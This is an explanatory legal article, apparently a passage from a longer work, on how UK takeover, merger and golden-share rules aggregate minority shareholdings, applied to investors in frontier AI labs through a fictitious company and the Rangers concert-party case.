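# Acting-in-concert rules and minority investors in AI companies

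## Why several small shareholdings can matter together

Acting-in-concert rules in company and investment law add together the shares of investors who cooperate. They exist because many legal protections apply only when a holding reaches a certain percentage. For example, a buyer may have to bid for the whole company, or ask a government's permission, once it holds 30% of the votes. If each investor were counted separately, three of them could buy 12% each, agree how to vote, and control 36% of the votes without any of them reaching the threshold.

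Britain has two kinds of rule on shareholders acting together. One is in the Takeover Code, which governs bids for UK companies (chiefly listed ones) and which the Takeover Panel writes and enforces. Under the Code, people act in concert when they cooperate, under an agreement or understanding, to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to defeat a bid for it. Lawyers call such a group a concert party. The other kind is in the articles of association, or internal constitutions, of some companies in which the government has a special share, also called a golden share.

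The same problem now arises at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need very large amounts of money and computing power, and have sought them from sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), chip suppliers and cloud providers, which rent out data-centre capacity. Amazon, for instance, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these investors hold a minority stake. But an investor that also sells the lab its chips, or that answers to a government, may have goals beyond the return on its shares, and several such investors may want the same thing, whether or not they have agreed on it.

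### What a shareholder gets

An ordinary share usually carries a vote and a claim on profits. The Companies Act 2006 gives shareholders one vote per share on a written resolution or a poll (a counted vote at a meeting). A company's articles can change that, so a founder's shares may carry ten votes each while an investor's carry none.

The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the Definition of "Acting in Concert" and Related Matters* (2022) explains why the Panel's Code Committee, which drafts the rules, considers both votes and equity. An investor with a large share of the votes can probably influence the company directly. A large share of the equity can give influence that does not depend on a vote, because the investor has a strong interest in the company's results and may act to support it, and the company may in turn act in the interests of such an important investor.

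Investors also get rights by contract, usually in a shareholders' agreement. They may be able to appoint a director, or an observer who attends board meetings without voting. They may also have a right to regular financial information and a veto over named decisions, such as the annual budget or the issue of new shares. A 5% investor with a veto over the budget may therefore have more influence over a company than a 20% investor without one.

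### The percentages that matter

Shareholders of a UK company make decisions by resolution. An ordinary resolution needs more than 50% of the votes. A special resolution needs at least 75%, so anyone with more than 25% can block it. The law requires a special resolution to change the articles of association, reduce the share capital or change the company's name, as the legal-services firm LegalVision explains in *What is a Special Resolution in England and Wales?* Changing the articles matters most for an AI company, because that is where it would put a restriction on who may own its shares.

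The Takeover Code sets its own threshold between those two lines, treating interests in shares carrying 30% of the votes as control. A person who reaches that level, alone or with others acting in concert, may have to make a mandatory offer, which is a bid for all the remaining shares. The obligation can also fall on a person who is already between 30% and 50% and goes higher, as the Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures, IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025) restates the rule.

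One respondent to the Panel's 2022 consultation asked why the Code sets the threshold for control at 30% and not 25%, arguing that a 25% shareholder has "negative control", the power to stop special resolutions. The Code Committee replied that the Code does not generally recognise negative control. A group of investors may therefore be able to block any change to a company's constitution without having control of the company under the Code.

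These thresholds assume that every shareholder votes. Under the Companies Act, only votes cast at a meeting count, so each abstention gives the remaining votes more weight. If shareholders cast a fraction *t* of all votes, a group needs more than 0.25 × *t* of the total to block a special resolution and more than 0.5 × *t* to carry an ordinary one.

| Votes cast, as a share of all votes | Needed to block a special resolution | Needed to pass an ordinary resolution |
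|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 25% | over 50% |
| 80% | over 20% | over 40% |
| 70% | over 17.5% | over 35% |
| 60% | over 15% | over 30% |

At 60% turnout, a shareholder just above the Code's 30% line can pass ordinary resolutions alone.

Many AI companies are private, and private companies may pass written resolutions without holding a meeting. For these, the Act counts the votes of every eligible member, so a shareholder who never replies has the same effect as one who refuses. If holders of 10% of the votes do not reply, refusals from holders of slightly more than 15% are enough to block a written special resolution. At a meeting with the same absentees, opponents would need more than 22.5%. Shareholders who do not reply therefore make a written resolution easier to block but not easier to pass, since even an ordinary resolution still needs more than 50% of all the votes.

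Companies rarely lose shareholder votes on their own proposals. Georgeson, a firm that advises companies on shareholder votes, found in its *2025 UK AGM Intelligence Report* that only one company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, had lost a vote on a resolution its management proposed. Shareholders may have been mostly content. But boards may also consult their large shareholders first and drop resolutions that would fail, in which case a blocking stake has most of its effect before anyone votes.

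### Material influence

In UK merger law, material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, treats it as the lowest of three levels of control in its December 2025 guidance. The higher levels are de facto control, where an investor can determine policy without a majority of the votes, and a controlling interest, generally more than 50%. Policy here means commercial strategy, including budgets, business plans, senior appointments and major investments. The CMA only has to show that an investor could use its influence, not that it has done so. UK national security law also uses the concept of material influence.

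A holding of more than 25% is usually enough for material influence where important decisions need a special resolution, even if one other person owns all the remaining shares. Below 25%, the CMA also looks for other evidence, and it has only rarely found material influence below 15%. It considers whether the investor could block special resolutions in practice, given attendance at recent meetings (for example, over the last three years). The law firm Willkie, in *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025), cites two findings of material influence between 15% and 25%. These concerned the broadcaster BSkyB's purchase of 17.9% of its rival ITV in 2007 and Amazon's interest of about 16% in the delivery company Deliveroo in 2020. A 17.9% stake is more than a quarter of the votes cast if turnout is below about 71.6%.

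Contracts can also contribute to material influence. A single board seat or observer is unlikely to confer it alone, and the CMA is not normally concerned about the ordinary protections of a minority investor, such as access to some information or a right to sell out. It is more concerned about dependence, such as when a company must buy all or most of an important input from its investor, cannot easily get it elsewhere, and could lose it if it does not follow a particular commercial policy. Close ties or economic dependence are not enough unless they let the investor affect strategic decisions. The CMA applied this reasoning in its March 2025 decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, where it found the evidence consistent with a high degree of influence although Microsoft had no voting rights.

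Such a flexible test creates uncertainty for investors. The British government proposed a closed list of factors that the CMA could consider, but the law firm Travers Smith reports in *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) that ministers appear to have shelved the bill, which leaves the CMA with wide discretion.

The material influence test mostly applies to one investor at a time, with an exception that directly affects small stakes. When the CMA assesses whether an investor could block a special resolution, it may take account of other shareholders it expects to vote the same way, even if they have not agreed to do so.

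### Special shares and the incentive to stay small

A special share is a single share that lets the government holding it veto specified changes to the company. Such shares were popular in the privatisations of the 1980s and early 1990s, particularly in the defence and nuclear sectors, according to *New controls over foreign investment in UK strategic infrastructure*, an article on the legal website Mondaq. The government can usually attend and speak at general meetings, and the company typically needs its consent to transfer shares or pay dividends.

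A special share can give a government power through its veto, even if the government owns almost none of the company. At OneWeb, a satellite operator, the British government had both a special share and an ordinary stake of about 17.6%. In an answer to a parliamentary question, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government said the special share gave it the final say over any future sale of the company and over other countries' access to its technology on national security grounds.

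Governments choose different things to veto. When the Czech investor Daniel Křetínský's EP Group bought Royal Mail in 2025, the share the UK government negotiated covered strategic decisions such as moving the headquarters, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Back to the future* (2025), by the law firm Mallesons, notes that the US government's golden share in US Steel, obtained when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, gives a veto over some business decisions but no power to block a later sale to a third party. This kind of veto over decisions works the same way whoever owns the shares.

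A veto over sales of significant stakes needs a threshold, and several buyers can each stay below it. After approving the Hinkley Point nuclear power station in 2016, in which the French company EDF and the state-sponsored China General Nuclear both had stakes, the UK government said that it would take a special share in every future nuclear project. According to Covington's *UK Foreign Investment* (2016), the purpose was to stop anyone selling a significant stake without the government's consent. If a company's articles define "significant" as 15%, a buyer who wants to avoid the government's scrutiny will stop at 14.9%. Three such buyers would together hold 44.7% without the government ever having had the chance to refuse.

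Some of those buyers may have planned it that way, while others may simply have wanted to avoid the paperwork. A lower threshold would catch more of both, but it would also bring more applications from investors who pose no risk. It would not solve the basic problem either, since buyers can stop below 5% as easily as below 15%. The alternative is to keep the threshold and count holdings together.

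### Three ways to add holdings together

Aggregation means adding together the holdings of several persons before comparing them with a threshold. The most direct basis for it is proof that they cooperate. The general definition in the Takeover Code, which appears in the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022/6B* (2022), takes this approach. It covers agreements and understandings, "whether formal or informal", so investors cannot escape it by leaving their arrangement unwritten. It is also well targeted, because it excludes shareholders who merely happen to agree. But cooperation is hard to prove, because those who know whether an understanding exists have a reason to deny it, and a regulator may have little more to go on than the timing of share purchases and a pattern of votes.

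Presumptions deal with that weakness by reversing the burden of proof. Normally the Panel would have to show that two shareholders were more likely than not cooperating (the "balance of probabilities" standard). A presumption treats certain related persons, such as a company and another company that controls it, as acting in concert unless they show otherwise.

The Panel uses presumptions partly because, without them, it would have to investigate the facts each time anyone who might be connected with a bidder or another shareholder dealt in a company's shares, which it called "unworkable in practice". It also reasons that people in the listed relationships have a significant degree of common interest, so it is sensible to start by assuming that they cooperate. A further reason, as with most reversed burdens of proof, is that the shareholders are better placed than the Panel to produce the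 evidence.

Reversing the burden of proof can decide the case. The Code Committee accepts that people who claim to have no dealings with each other can seldom prove it definitively. It concludes that the Panel should be cautious about releasing them from the presumption in advance, because their later conduct is still unknown, and that the presumption should stand unless there is compelling evidence against it. The shares of two related funds may therefore be counted together even if the funds act independently. The dispute is then about which relationships belong on the list of presumptions. For a relationship not on the list, such as two suppliers with the same customer, the regulator bears the burden of proof.

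A category cap limits the total that a class of investors, such as all foreigners or all state investors, may hold in a company. It applies even if the members of the class are rivals, so nobody has to prove or disprove an understanding between them. A company can check its position from its share register, provided it knows who is behind each name. However, under a 30% limit on state investors, a fund from one country could be unable to buy because funds from three others had bought first. The limit would also not count shares held by a private chip supplier that cooperated with a state fund.

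### Example Lab

Fixed numbers make the differences between these methods easier to see. Example Lab is a fictitious UK company that develops frontier AI models. Each share carries one vote, and the company has the following shareholders.

| Shareholder | Nationality | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| State A's first fund | Foreign | 8% |
| State A's second fund | Foreign | 8% |
| State B's fund | Foreign | 6% |
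| Chip supplier | Foreign | 8% |
| First cloud provider | Foreign | 12% |
| Second cloud provider | Foreign | 9% |
| Founders, staff and British funds | British | 49% |

The three state funds together hold 22%, including 16% held by State A's two funds. The chip supplier and the two cloud providers together hold 29%. Combined, the six foreign investors hold 51%, although the largest has only 12%. The register does not show whether any of the six have discussed how to vote.

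## The Takeover Code: who is presumed to act together

The Takeover Panel can treat shareholders such as Example Lab's six foreign investors as a concert party by establishing that they have an agreement or understanding, or by relying on one of ten presumptions. Each presumption covers a kind of relationship, such as that between a company and its controlling shareholder. Both routes depend on the Code's definition of acting in concert, which is narrower than the everyday idea of cooperation.

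### Cooperation has to aim at control

Shareholders with an agreement between them are a concert party only if they also "co-operate to obtain or consolidate control" of the company, or to defeat a bid for it. Control means reaching the Code's 30% threshold, whether or not the holder can run the company in practice.

Suppose Example Lab's chip supplier and its first cloud provider agree, perhaps in writing, on the prices they will charge the lab. The agreement may affect the lab more than any shareholder vote, but the definition probably does not cover them because they want revenue from the lab, not a controlling block of its shares. The definition probably would not cover the two cloud providers either if they agreed which of them would host the lab's models, or if they both pressed the lab to delay a product that competed with their own. Competition law may still forbid some of these arrangements.

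Voting agreements are harder to classify. If the two cloud providers agreed to vote against the lab building its own data centres, they would be using their combined 21% of the votes to decide a question of policy. If the chip supplier and State B's fund joined them, the group would have 35% of the votes, and an agreement about who should sit on the board would look much more like an attempt to obtain control, even if their motive was to protect their sales.

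The Takeover Panel's *The Takeover Code* (2023) addresses shareholder campaigns in a note on Rule 9, the mandatory offer rule, headed "Collective shareholder action". The Panel does not normally regard shareholders as acting in concert merely because they vote together on a particular resolution. It does normally presume that they are acting in concert when they call, or threaten to call, a general meeting to consider a proposal that seeks control of the board. To decide whether a proposal seeks control, the Panel mainly considers how closely the proposed directors are connected with the shareholders who put them forward. It also considers how many seats the directors would fill and whether the shareholders would benefit other than through their shares.

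A supplier's sales contract with the lab could count against the supplier under that last factor. If the cloud providers tried to replace most of Example Lab's board with their own executives, the presumption would almost certainly apply. It normally would not apply if they proposed directors with no connection to them, even if those directors favoured buying more cloud capacity.

The test is narrow partly because shareholders of listed companies often need to talk to each other. *Acting in concert and collaborative shareholder engagement*, a guide for investors, finds a "clear intent among regulators" that these rules should not inhibit shareholders who cooperate on environmental, social and governance matters. The Panel's Code Committee took a similar view in a statement on activism, rejecting a suggestion that activists should face additional rules. It said the only question is whether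 the activists' conduct amounts to acting in concert and, if so, for how long (Takeover Panel, 2008).

The narrow test leaves out much of what a government might worry about at a frontier lab. Two investors could agree to seek early access to the lab's models, or to keep it from selling to a particular country, without wanting control in the Code's sense.

### Ownership links of 30%

The two presumptions that matter most for corporate investors concern ownership, and both took their present form on 20 February 2023.

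Presumption (1) (here, the "control presumption") covers a company and any other company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same controller. For this purpose, control means an interest in 30% or more of the votes or in a majority of the equity. Presumption (2) (the "equity presumption") covers two companies if one has an interest in 30% or more of the other's equity, whether or not the shares carry votes. It also covers every company that the control presumption links to either of them. "Company" includes partnerships, trusts and individuals, so a founder or a family trust can be at the top of a group.

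The Panel treats votes and equity differently along a chain of ownership. Suppose A holds 30% of B, and B holds 30% of C. If the shares carry votes, the Panel presumes that A controls C, because control does not dilute from one link to the next. If the shares are non-voting equity, the Panel multiplies the percentages, so A has an interest of only 30% × 30% = 9% in C, and the equity presumption does not treat A and C as acting together. This makes sense because a shareholder who can direct B can direct how B uses all its votes in C, but a shareholder with a claim on 30% of B's profits has only a small stake in how well C performs.

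Before 2023 the threshold for the presumption was 20% of the equity. The Takeover Panel gave several reasons for changing it. A shareholder with between 20% and 29.9% of a company's votes was presumed to act in concert with the company, even though the Code did not treat that shareholder as controlling it. The old presumption also ignored votes that came without equity, counted only a limited number of links in a chain of ownership, and did not explicitly cover individuals or partnerships as owners.

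The BVCA, the trade body for British private equity and venture capital, complained in January 2023 that the new threshold was still too strict because it would cover companies an investor did not control, including some controlled by a third-party shareholder. The Code Committee accepts that the Panel should be able to release an investor from the presumptions where somebody else has more than half the votes, but the investor has to ask first. The BVCA's members therefore have to check each of their holdings even where the answer is fairly obvious.

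The higher threshold matters most at an AI lab when the lab's suppliers own stakes in each other. Suppose Example Lab's chip supplier owned 25% of the lab's first cloud provider. Before 2023, the Code would have presumed that the two were acting in concert, with a combined 20% of the lab's votes. Today they count separately, at 8% and 12%, unless the chip supplier's stake in the cloud provider reaches 30%.

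An investor cannot stay below 30% by holding options instead of shares. Since 2023, options to buy shares and derivatives that gain when the price rises have counted towards both thresholds, so a chip supplier with 22% of a cloud provider and options over another 8% would be at 30%. One respondent to the Panel's consultation objected that the holder of such a position cannot in practice control the shares. The Code Committee answered that other parts of the Code already treated these positions as interests in shares, following consultations between 2005 and 2007. An investor can normally subtract a short position only if it matches the long one in class of security, type of product, terms and counterparty, so a hedge with a different bank would not normally reduce the total.

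Investing in the same company does not by itself create a link between the investors. The Code Committee gave the example of two private equity firms that each own half of a company. If one firm bids for another business, the Panel does not presume that the other firm is acting with it. If the jointly owned company makes the bid, the Panel presumes that both firms are acting with that company. The only shareholding that Example Lab's chip supplier and cloud providers have in common is in the lab itself, and each holds far less than 30% of it, so neither presumption links them.

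### Funds, joint bids and joint ventures

Some investors hold shares in a company through a fund, so the Panel has to decide who has the interest in those shares. A manager with discretion over a client's shares has the interest in them. The client has no interest if the manager is independent and has absolute discretion over dealing, voting and whether to accept a bid. A client that has kept some power to intervene still normally has no interest as long as it does not use that power.

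The Panel treats a pooled fund as a company and an investor's share of the fund as equity in it, so an investor with 30% of a fund is presumed to act in concert with the fund. A&O Shearman's *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors* describes the change from a fund investor's point of view. All the respondents to the consultation queried the change, because a limited partner (an investor who supplies money to a partnership but does not manage it) is passive by definition. The Code Committee replied that a limited partner still benefits when the fund does well, and so has a reason to act in its interests.

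This matters for sovereign wealth funds that invest both directly and through venture capital firms. Suppose one of the British funds on Example Lab's register held 5% of the lab, and State B had supplied 35% of that fund's money. The Panel would presume that State B and the fund were acting in concert, and their combined holding would be 11% rather than the 6% shown against State B's name. If State B had supplied 25%, the presumption would not apply. When the money passes through several funds, the equity presumption normally counts an indirect interest only if every link in the chain is at least 30%.

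The rules are stricter when investors set up a new company to make a bid. Every shareholder in the new company is presumed to act in concert with it, even one with a 1% stake. The Panel may make an exception for the rest of a shareholder's organisation, such as the asset management arm of a bank that has put money into the bid. It normally does so if the shareholder's stake in the new company is 10% or less and the Panel is satisfied that the other parts of the organisation are independent. Between 10% and 30%, the decision depends on facts such as how good the information barriers are and whether the bid is hostile. At 30% or more, the Panel will not normally make an exception.

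Those rules cover only a vehicle formed to make an offer. If State A, State B and the chip supplier set up a company to bid for Example Lab, the Panel would presume all three to be acting in concert with that company. If they set it up to buy 15% of the lab instead, the ordinary 30% tests would apply to each investor's stake in the company. The Panel could still find an actual understanding, but only if it showed that the understanding was about control.

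Joint ventures are one of the few ways suppliers might come within the presumptions. For example, Example Lab's chip supplier and its first cloud provider might each own half of a company that builds data centres. The chip supplier would have more than 30% of the venture's equity, and the cloud provider would control the venture in the Code's sense because it would have more than 30% of the votes. The equity presumption would therefore treat the two partners as acting in concert, with a combined holding of 20% in the lab.

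However, the Panel is likely to release the partners from the presumption. The Code Committee considers that owning shares in a joint venture does not give one partner a reason to support the other outside it. That reasoning is persuasive when the venture has nothing to do with the company whose shares are in question. It is weaker if the data centres were built for Example Lab, since both partners would then lose money if the lab took its business elsewhere. The Code Committee did not discuss such a case, and the partners would need to consult the Panel.

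### Governments and their funds

When the Panel consulted on the new presumptions, several respondents asked how these would apply to sovereign wealth funds and other government-owned entities. The Panel Executive, the Panel's permanent staff, had for some time treated a state like the parent company of a corporate group. It generally presumed that a government-owned entity was acting in concert with its government and with every other entity that government owned or controlled. The Code Committee agreed that this approach could continue under the new rules.

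The state can ask the Executive to treat one of its entities as separate from the rest. The Executive considers whether the entity is a separate legal body with its own investment mandate, governance and management, and whether it operates separately from the government and the state's other entities. If the Executive is satisfied, it treats the entity and its subsidiaries as one group and the government and everything else it owns as another. The Code Committee thought it right to be more flexible with a sovereign state than with a holding company, because a state has many functions while a holding company exists only to own or manage the companies below it.

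These factors concern how an entity is organised, but even a well-organised fund may do what its government wants when the matter is important enough. The Panel can take this into account, because it decides case by case and the general definition of acting in concert still applies, but it would need to know that the government had intervened. A fund chaired by a minister would find it harder to show separate management than one with a professional board, although a minister who is not on the board may have just as much influence.

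The British government has needed an exception from the rules on concert parties. During the banking crisis of 2008 the Treasury took shares in several banks, which raised the question of whether the banks now formed one concert party. *The Takeover Code (Concert Parties) Regulations 2008* (2008) provided that, for the purposes of Rule 9, the banks were not to count as acting in concert with each other or with the Treasury merely because the Treasury held shares in each of them. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2008), a blog post, notes that the regulations came into force at noon on 28 November. A foreign government in the same position would have to persuade the Panel not to treat the companies it held shares in as a concert party.

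At Example Lab, State A's two funds are presumed to act in concert, and together they hold 16%. If State A showed that one of them was independent, the Panel would count them separately, at 8% each. Either way, it would count State B's 6% separately. Funds of different states are not presumed to act in concert merely because the states are close allies, run a joint AI programme or invested in the lab on the same day. Unless the funds made a joint bid or the lab floated, the Panel could add State B's shares to State A's only by establishing an actual understanding, as it did with a group of shareholders in the Scottish football club Rangers.

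State A's group could grow through the control presumption, because a state counts together with the companies it controls. If State A's first fund also held 30% of the votes in Example Lab's first cloud provider, the provider's 12% would be added to State A's 16%, for a total of 28%. If the fund held 29% of the provider's votes, the presumption would not apply and State A's total would stay at 16%, even though its real influence over the provider would be almost the same.

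### What happens at 30%

The Panel adds holdings together mainly because of Rule 9, which requires a person or concert party to bid for the rest of the company if it reaches 30% of the votes, or if it already holds between 30% and 50% and buys more. HSF Kramer's *Acting in concert under the UK Takeover Code* (2023) explains that the Panel treats the concert party as a single person, so one member's purchase can affect the others.

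The offer has to be in cash, or include a cash alternative, at no less than the highest price the buyer or its concert party paid in the previous 12 months. At a lab worth £100 billion, a group that went from 29% to 30% would have to offer about £70 billion for the remaining shares. Few investors would cross the threshold on those terms unless they wanted the whole company, so in practice Rule 9 limits how much a concert party buys.

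The Code places less of a limit on what the group can do with shares it already has. Under a note headed "Coming together to act in concert", the Panel does not normally require an offer when shareholders who bought their shares independently later form a group, even if they hold more than 30% between them. It restricts only their purchases from then on. If Example Lab were subject to the Code, the chip supplier, the two cloud providers and State B's fund could agree to use their existing 35% to take control of the board without having to make an offer, as long as none of them bought more shares.

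If the group included all six foreign investors, it would hold 51%. Once a group holds more than 50%, further purchases by its members do not normally require an offer unless one member's own holding reaches 30% or increases while between 30% and 50%. But if the investors had reached their understanding before buying, the purchase that took the group to 30% would have required an offer under Rule 9, so the date of the understanding may matter as much as whether there was one.

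Two other features of Rule 9 matter to companies that raise money often. Buying a warrant or a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) that gives a right to new shares does not normally trigger the rule, but exercising that right can. An investor may therefore build up a large future stake while its current one remains small. When a new share issue would take an investor past 30%, the Panel will normally waive the requirement to make an offer if independent shareholders vote to approve the issue. A lab that needs the money would probably recommend that they approve it.

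### Which companies the Code covers

Example Lab is a private company, so none of these rules applies to it yet. The Code covers companies with a registered office in the UK, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man. Since 3 February 2025, it has generally applied to them only if their securities trade on a UK market or on an exchange in those islands, or did so within the previous two years. Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* summarises the current scope. The Code used to cover unlisted public companies too, and some private companies whose shares had been publicly traded in the previous ten years, and a transitional arrangement keeps some of those companies covered until February 2027.

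The Code does not cover a British lab whose shares do not trade on a market, even if the lab has hundreds of investors and a higher valuation than most listed companies. It also does not cover British companies whose shares trade only in New York, or OpenAI and Anthropic, which are incorporated in Delaware. A private company can use the Code's definition in its articles, but the Panel would not enforce it.

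The narrower scope made sense for most of the companies it removed from the Code, which were small and had little reason to bear the cost of a regime designed for public markets. But it also means that a frontier lab's largest investors may buy all their shares before the Code applies. When the lab floats, they are already shareholders, and Rule 9 mainly applies to any further shares they buy.

### A flotation of Example Lab

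Presumption (10) covers shareholders in a private company who become shareholders in a company subject to the Code, at a flotation or otherwise. It also covers those who sell a private company in exchange for new shares in a Code company, and since 2023 it has applied to members of a partnership in the same way. It is the only one of the ten presumptions that could treat a state fund, a chip supplier and a cloud provider as acting together when they have no ownership links with each other but owned the same private company.

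Read literally, the presumption would make all of Example Lab's shareholders a single concert party. The Executive will exclude shareholders who can show that they "do not have a common interest" and that they act independently and will continue to do so. In most cases, according to the Takeover Panel, at least some shareholders can be shown to fall outside the concert party.

The Executive may be willing to release from the presumption shareholders with very small holdings, and passive shareholders who take no part in day-to-day management, including independent institutions and private equity firms. It may also release non-founder employees and managers who received their shares through their jobs, employee benefit trusts, and shareholders whose relationship has broken down. It is unlikely to release founders, members of a core group that keeps its influence over the company, or people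 who took part in an earlier management buy-out or joint bid for it.

State B's fund would have a good case if it had no seat on Example Lab's board. So would each of State A's funds, although the control presumption would still treat them as acting in concert with each other. The suppliers are harder to classify. A cloud provider might call itself passive because it takes no part in running the lab, but a provider with a board seat, a veto over the budget and the contract for most of the lab's computing power could well belong to a core group with influence. The Code does not define that phrase, so an investor who has a veto but never attends a management meeting might or might not belong to such a group.

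The effect on the percentages depends on whom the Panel releases. Suppose the founders hold 20 of the 49 percentage points registered to founders, staff and British funds, and the lab issues 25 new shares to the public for every 100 existing ones. If no existing shareholder buys or sells, each existing holding falls to four-fifths of its former percentage.

| Shareholders counted together | Before flotation | After flotation |
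|---|---|---|
| All existing shareholders | 100% | 80% |
| Founders and three suppliers | 49% | 39.2% |
| Founders and two cloud providers | 41% | 32.8% |
| Founders and first cloud provider | 32% | 25.6% |
| Founders | 20% | 16% |
| Three suppliers | 29% | 23.2% |
| State A's two funds | 16% | 12.8% |

If the founders and both cloud providers could not rebut the presumption, they would together hold 32.8% of the votes at flotation. They would not have to make an offer, because they acquired their holdings before it, but a later purchase by any of them could trigger Rule 9. If the group included only the founders and the first cloud provider, it could buy a further 4.3% of the votes without reaching the threshold.

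Presumption (10) can therefore group early investors together, but the group is likely to form around the founders. The Panel would most readily release passive institutions from the presumption, and a sovereign wealth fund that had bought a small stake and stayed quiet would look like one. The presumption would be little help to a government worried that foreign investors might act together against the founders, because it puts the founders and their closest backers in the same group.

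The parties would have to settle much of this before trading began. Since 4 February 2026, a company whose flotation will bring it under the Code has had to disclose details of any person or concert party expected to hold 30% or more of the votes. These details must appear in the admission document, which investors receive before the shares are listed. Davis Polk's *UK takeovers mid-year recap* (2026) and Travers Smith both report that the company must consult the Panel about the disclosure. This rule would require the company to disclose a group with 32.8%, but not State A's group at 12.8%.

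### Founders' extra votes and voting agreements

The percentages change again if the founders' shares carry extra votes, which is common among technology companies. The February 2026 amendments also deal with these dual-class structures. According to Hogan Lovells' *Summary of Takeover Code changes on dual class share structures*, these changes mainly concern shares that carry several votes from the start and later convert into ordinary shares, or disappear, on a trigger event such as the end of a fixed number of years.

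Suppose each of the founders' 20 shares carries ten votes. After the flotation there are 125 shares, and the other 105 carry one vote each, so the total is 200 + 105 = 305 votes. The founders have 65.6% of the votes, and the six foreign investors, with 51 shares, have 16.7%. When the founders' shares convert to one vote each, the founders fall to 16% and the foreign investors rise to 40.8% without buying any shares.

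If the six were a concert party, the conversion would carry them past 30%. Rule 9 normally requires somebody to acquire an interest in shares, which left some doubt about whether it covered increases of this kind. BCLP's *Takeover Panel consultation and new practice statements* (2025) describes the amendments as clarifying how the mandatory offer rule applies when a trigger event raises a shareholder's percentage of the votes. Investors in a dual-class lab therefore have to consider what their stake will be after conversion and whom the Panel would then count with them.

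For its offer to succeed, a bidder for a dual-class company also needs more than 50% of the current votes and more than 50% of the votes that would remain immediately after the extra votes had gone. At Example Lab, the founders alone could give a bidder only the first majority and the other shareholders only the second, so neither group could sell control without some support from the other.

The Code's treatment of voting agreements may change next. On 9 July 2026 the Panel published a consultation on miscellaneous amendments, including one to Note 5 on the definition of acting in concert. HSF Kramer's *UK public M&A monthly activity update July 2026* (2026) reports that the proposals address when an agreement about voting, or one restricting what a shareholder may do with its shares, will make its parties a concert party. The consultation closed on 2 October. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom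 Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026) describes the package as "housekeeping" that mostly codifies the Panel's existing practice.

Even if it is only housekeeping, it could matter to a lab that makes its large investors promise to support the board. Such a promise may be meant to keep a supplier from using its votes to gain influence. But if the agreement put the supplier in a concert party with the directors, the supplier's shares would be counted together with the founders' shares. Two cloud providers that had each promised to vote with Example Lab's founders on the board could be in a group with 32.8% of the listed company. They might then be unable to buy another share without the risk of having to bid for the whole company.

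## Rangers: proving an unwritten understanding between shareholders

Three supporters of Rangers bought shares in the Scottish football club at the end of 2014. No presumption linked them to Dave King, a fellow supporter and businessman living in South Africa, so the Takeover Panel had to establish that the four had an understanding about obtaining control before it could treat them as a concert party. King denied it, and more than four years passed before he made the offer that the Code required.

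### Who bought the shares

The club's parent company, Rangers International Football Club plc, was short of money in 2014, and many fans wanted a new board. In October King emailed the company's chief executive, proposing to invest £16 million, half as debt and half as equity. He would provide £8 million, and a group including George Letham, who had already lent the club money, would provide the rest. The investors would supply four directors, with King as chairman.

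According to the Takeover Panel's *Ruling of the Hearings Committee* (2019), the club's chairman warned King that the investors would probably count as a concert party. The board rejected the proposal. King then asked Letham and another member of the group, Paul Murray, to find out whether institutional shareholders would sell a blocking stake of 25% plus one share, but nothing came of this.

In December shareholders voted the representative of Laxey Partners, which held just over 16%, off the board. Laxey was now willing to sell to Letham and George Taylor, a businessman in Hong Kong, but not to King. On 27 December Letham emailed King that Laxey would sell at 20p a share and that Letham, Taylor and Douglas Park, who owned a coach company, would split the stake. Two other institutions, Artemis and possibly Miton, might sell at the same price. Letham suggested doing these deals "simultaneously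 with the Laxey deal before the end of the year".

Letham, Taylor and Park bought Laxey's shares on 31 December. The same day, King told his broker, Cantor Fitzgerald, to buy the Artemis and Miton holdings and whatever a third institution would sell. The buyer was New Oasis Asset Limited (NOAL), a British Virgin Islands company owned by the trustee of King's family trust.

| Buyer | Date | Votes acquired |
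|---|---|---|
| Taylor | September and October 2014 | 3.16% |
| Letham, Taylor and Park | 31 December 2014 | 16.32% |
| NOAL, on King's instructions | 2 January 2015 | 14.57% |
| Total | | 34.05% |

*Learnings from Some Recent Contested Cases Before the UK Takeover Panel* (Sagayam, 2017) gives NOAL's purchase as 14.75%, but the figures add up to the Panel's total of 34.05% only if the purchase was 14.57%. Later in January NOAL called a general meeting to replace the directors, and King became chairman.

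### How the Panel inferred an understanding

Letham admitted acting in concert with Taylor and Park, so the dispute was about whether King was part of the group. Direct evidence of an understanding is rare, so the Panel can rely on reasonable inferences from all the circumstances, as Sagayam explains. In a 1989 ruling on Guinness's takeover of the drinks company Distillers, the Panel treated "nods and winks" as enough.

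The most damaging evidence against King was an email from Letham on 31 December. Letham reminded King that his own group would hold 19.7% after buying Laxey's shares. He said they should buy only the 10% held by Artemis if they intended to stay under 30%, because otherwise "we will have to make a mandatory offer". An investor acting alone has no reason to count somebody else's shares towards his own limit. The Panel's Hearings Committee, which reviews the Executive's rulings, concluded that Letham, at least, thought he and King were acting in concert.

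The December emails ruled out the possibility that the four supporters had acted separately. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2017) reports that the emails revealed that King and Letham each knew what the other intended to buy. The emails also recorded which buyers would approach which sellers. Most of the other facts would also fit four supporters acting separately. Each might have disliked the board, bought when institutions became willing to sell, and then voted to replace the directors, which would explain why they bought at the same time and price.

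The October proposal showed a connection to control because it included a plan for the board. But it probably would not have been enough without the later emails. The Rangers board, which complained to the Panel in January 2015, had received the proposal. Even so, the Hearings Committee said that without the emails between King and Letham, it might well have been impossible to prove that they had acted in concert.

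The Executive obtained those emails from Cantor Fitzgerald, not from King. On 9 January 2015 King told the Executive by telephone that he had not discussed the purchases with Letham in advance. He later said that he had deleted his emails and could not recover them. In 2019 the Hearings Committee found no evidence that he could have recovered them, but held that he had broken the Code by giving a misleading account and by not explaining why he could not do so.

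### King's defences

Investors in an AI lab could make most of King's arguments. He pointed out that he had put the word "consortium" in quotation marks in his October proposal and that the Rangers investors had no formal arrangement. The Hearings Committee replied that a loose group of people cooperating for a common purpose could be a concert party.

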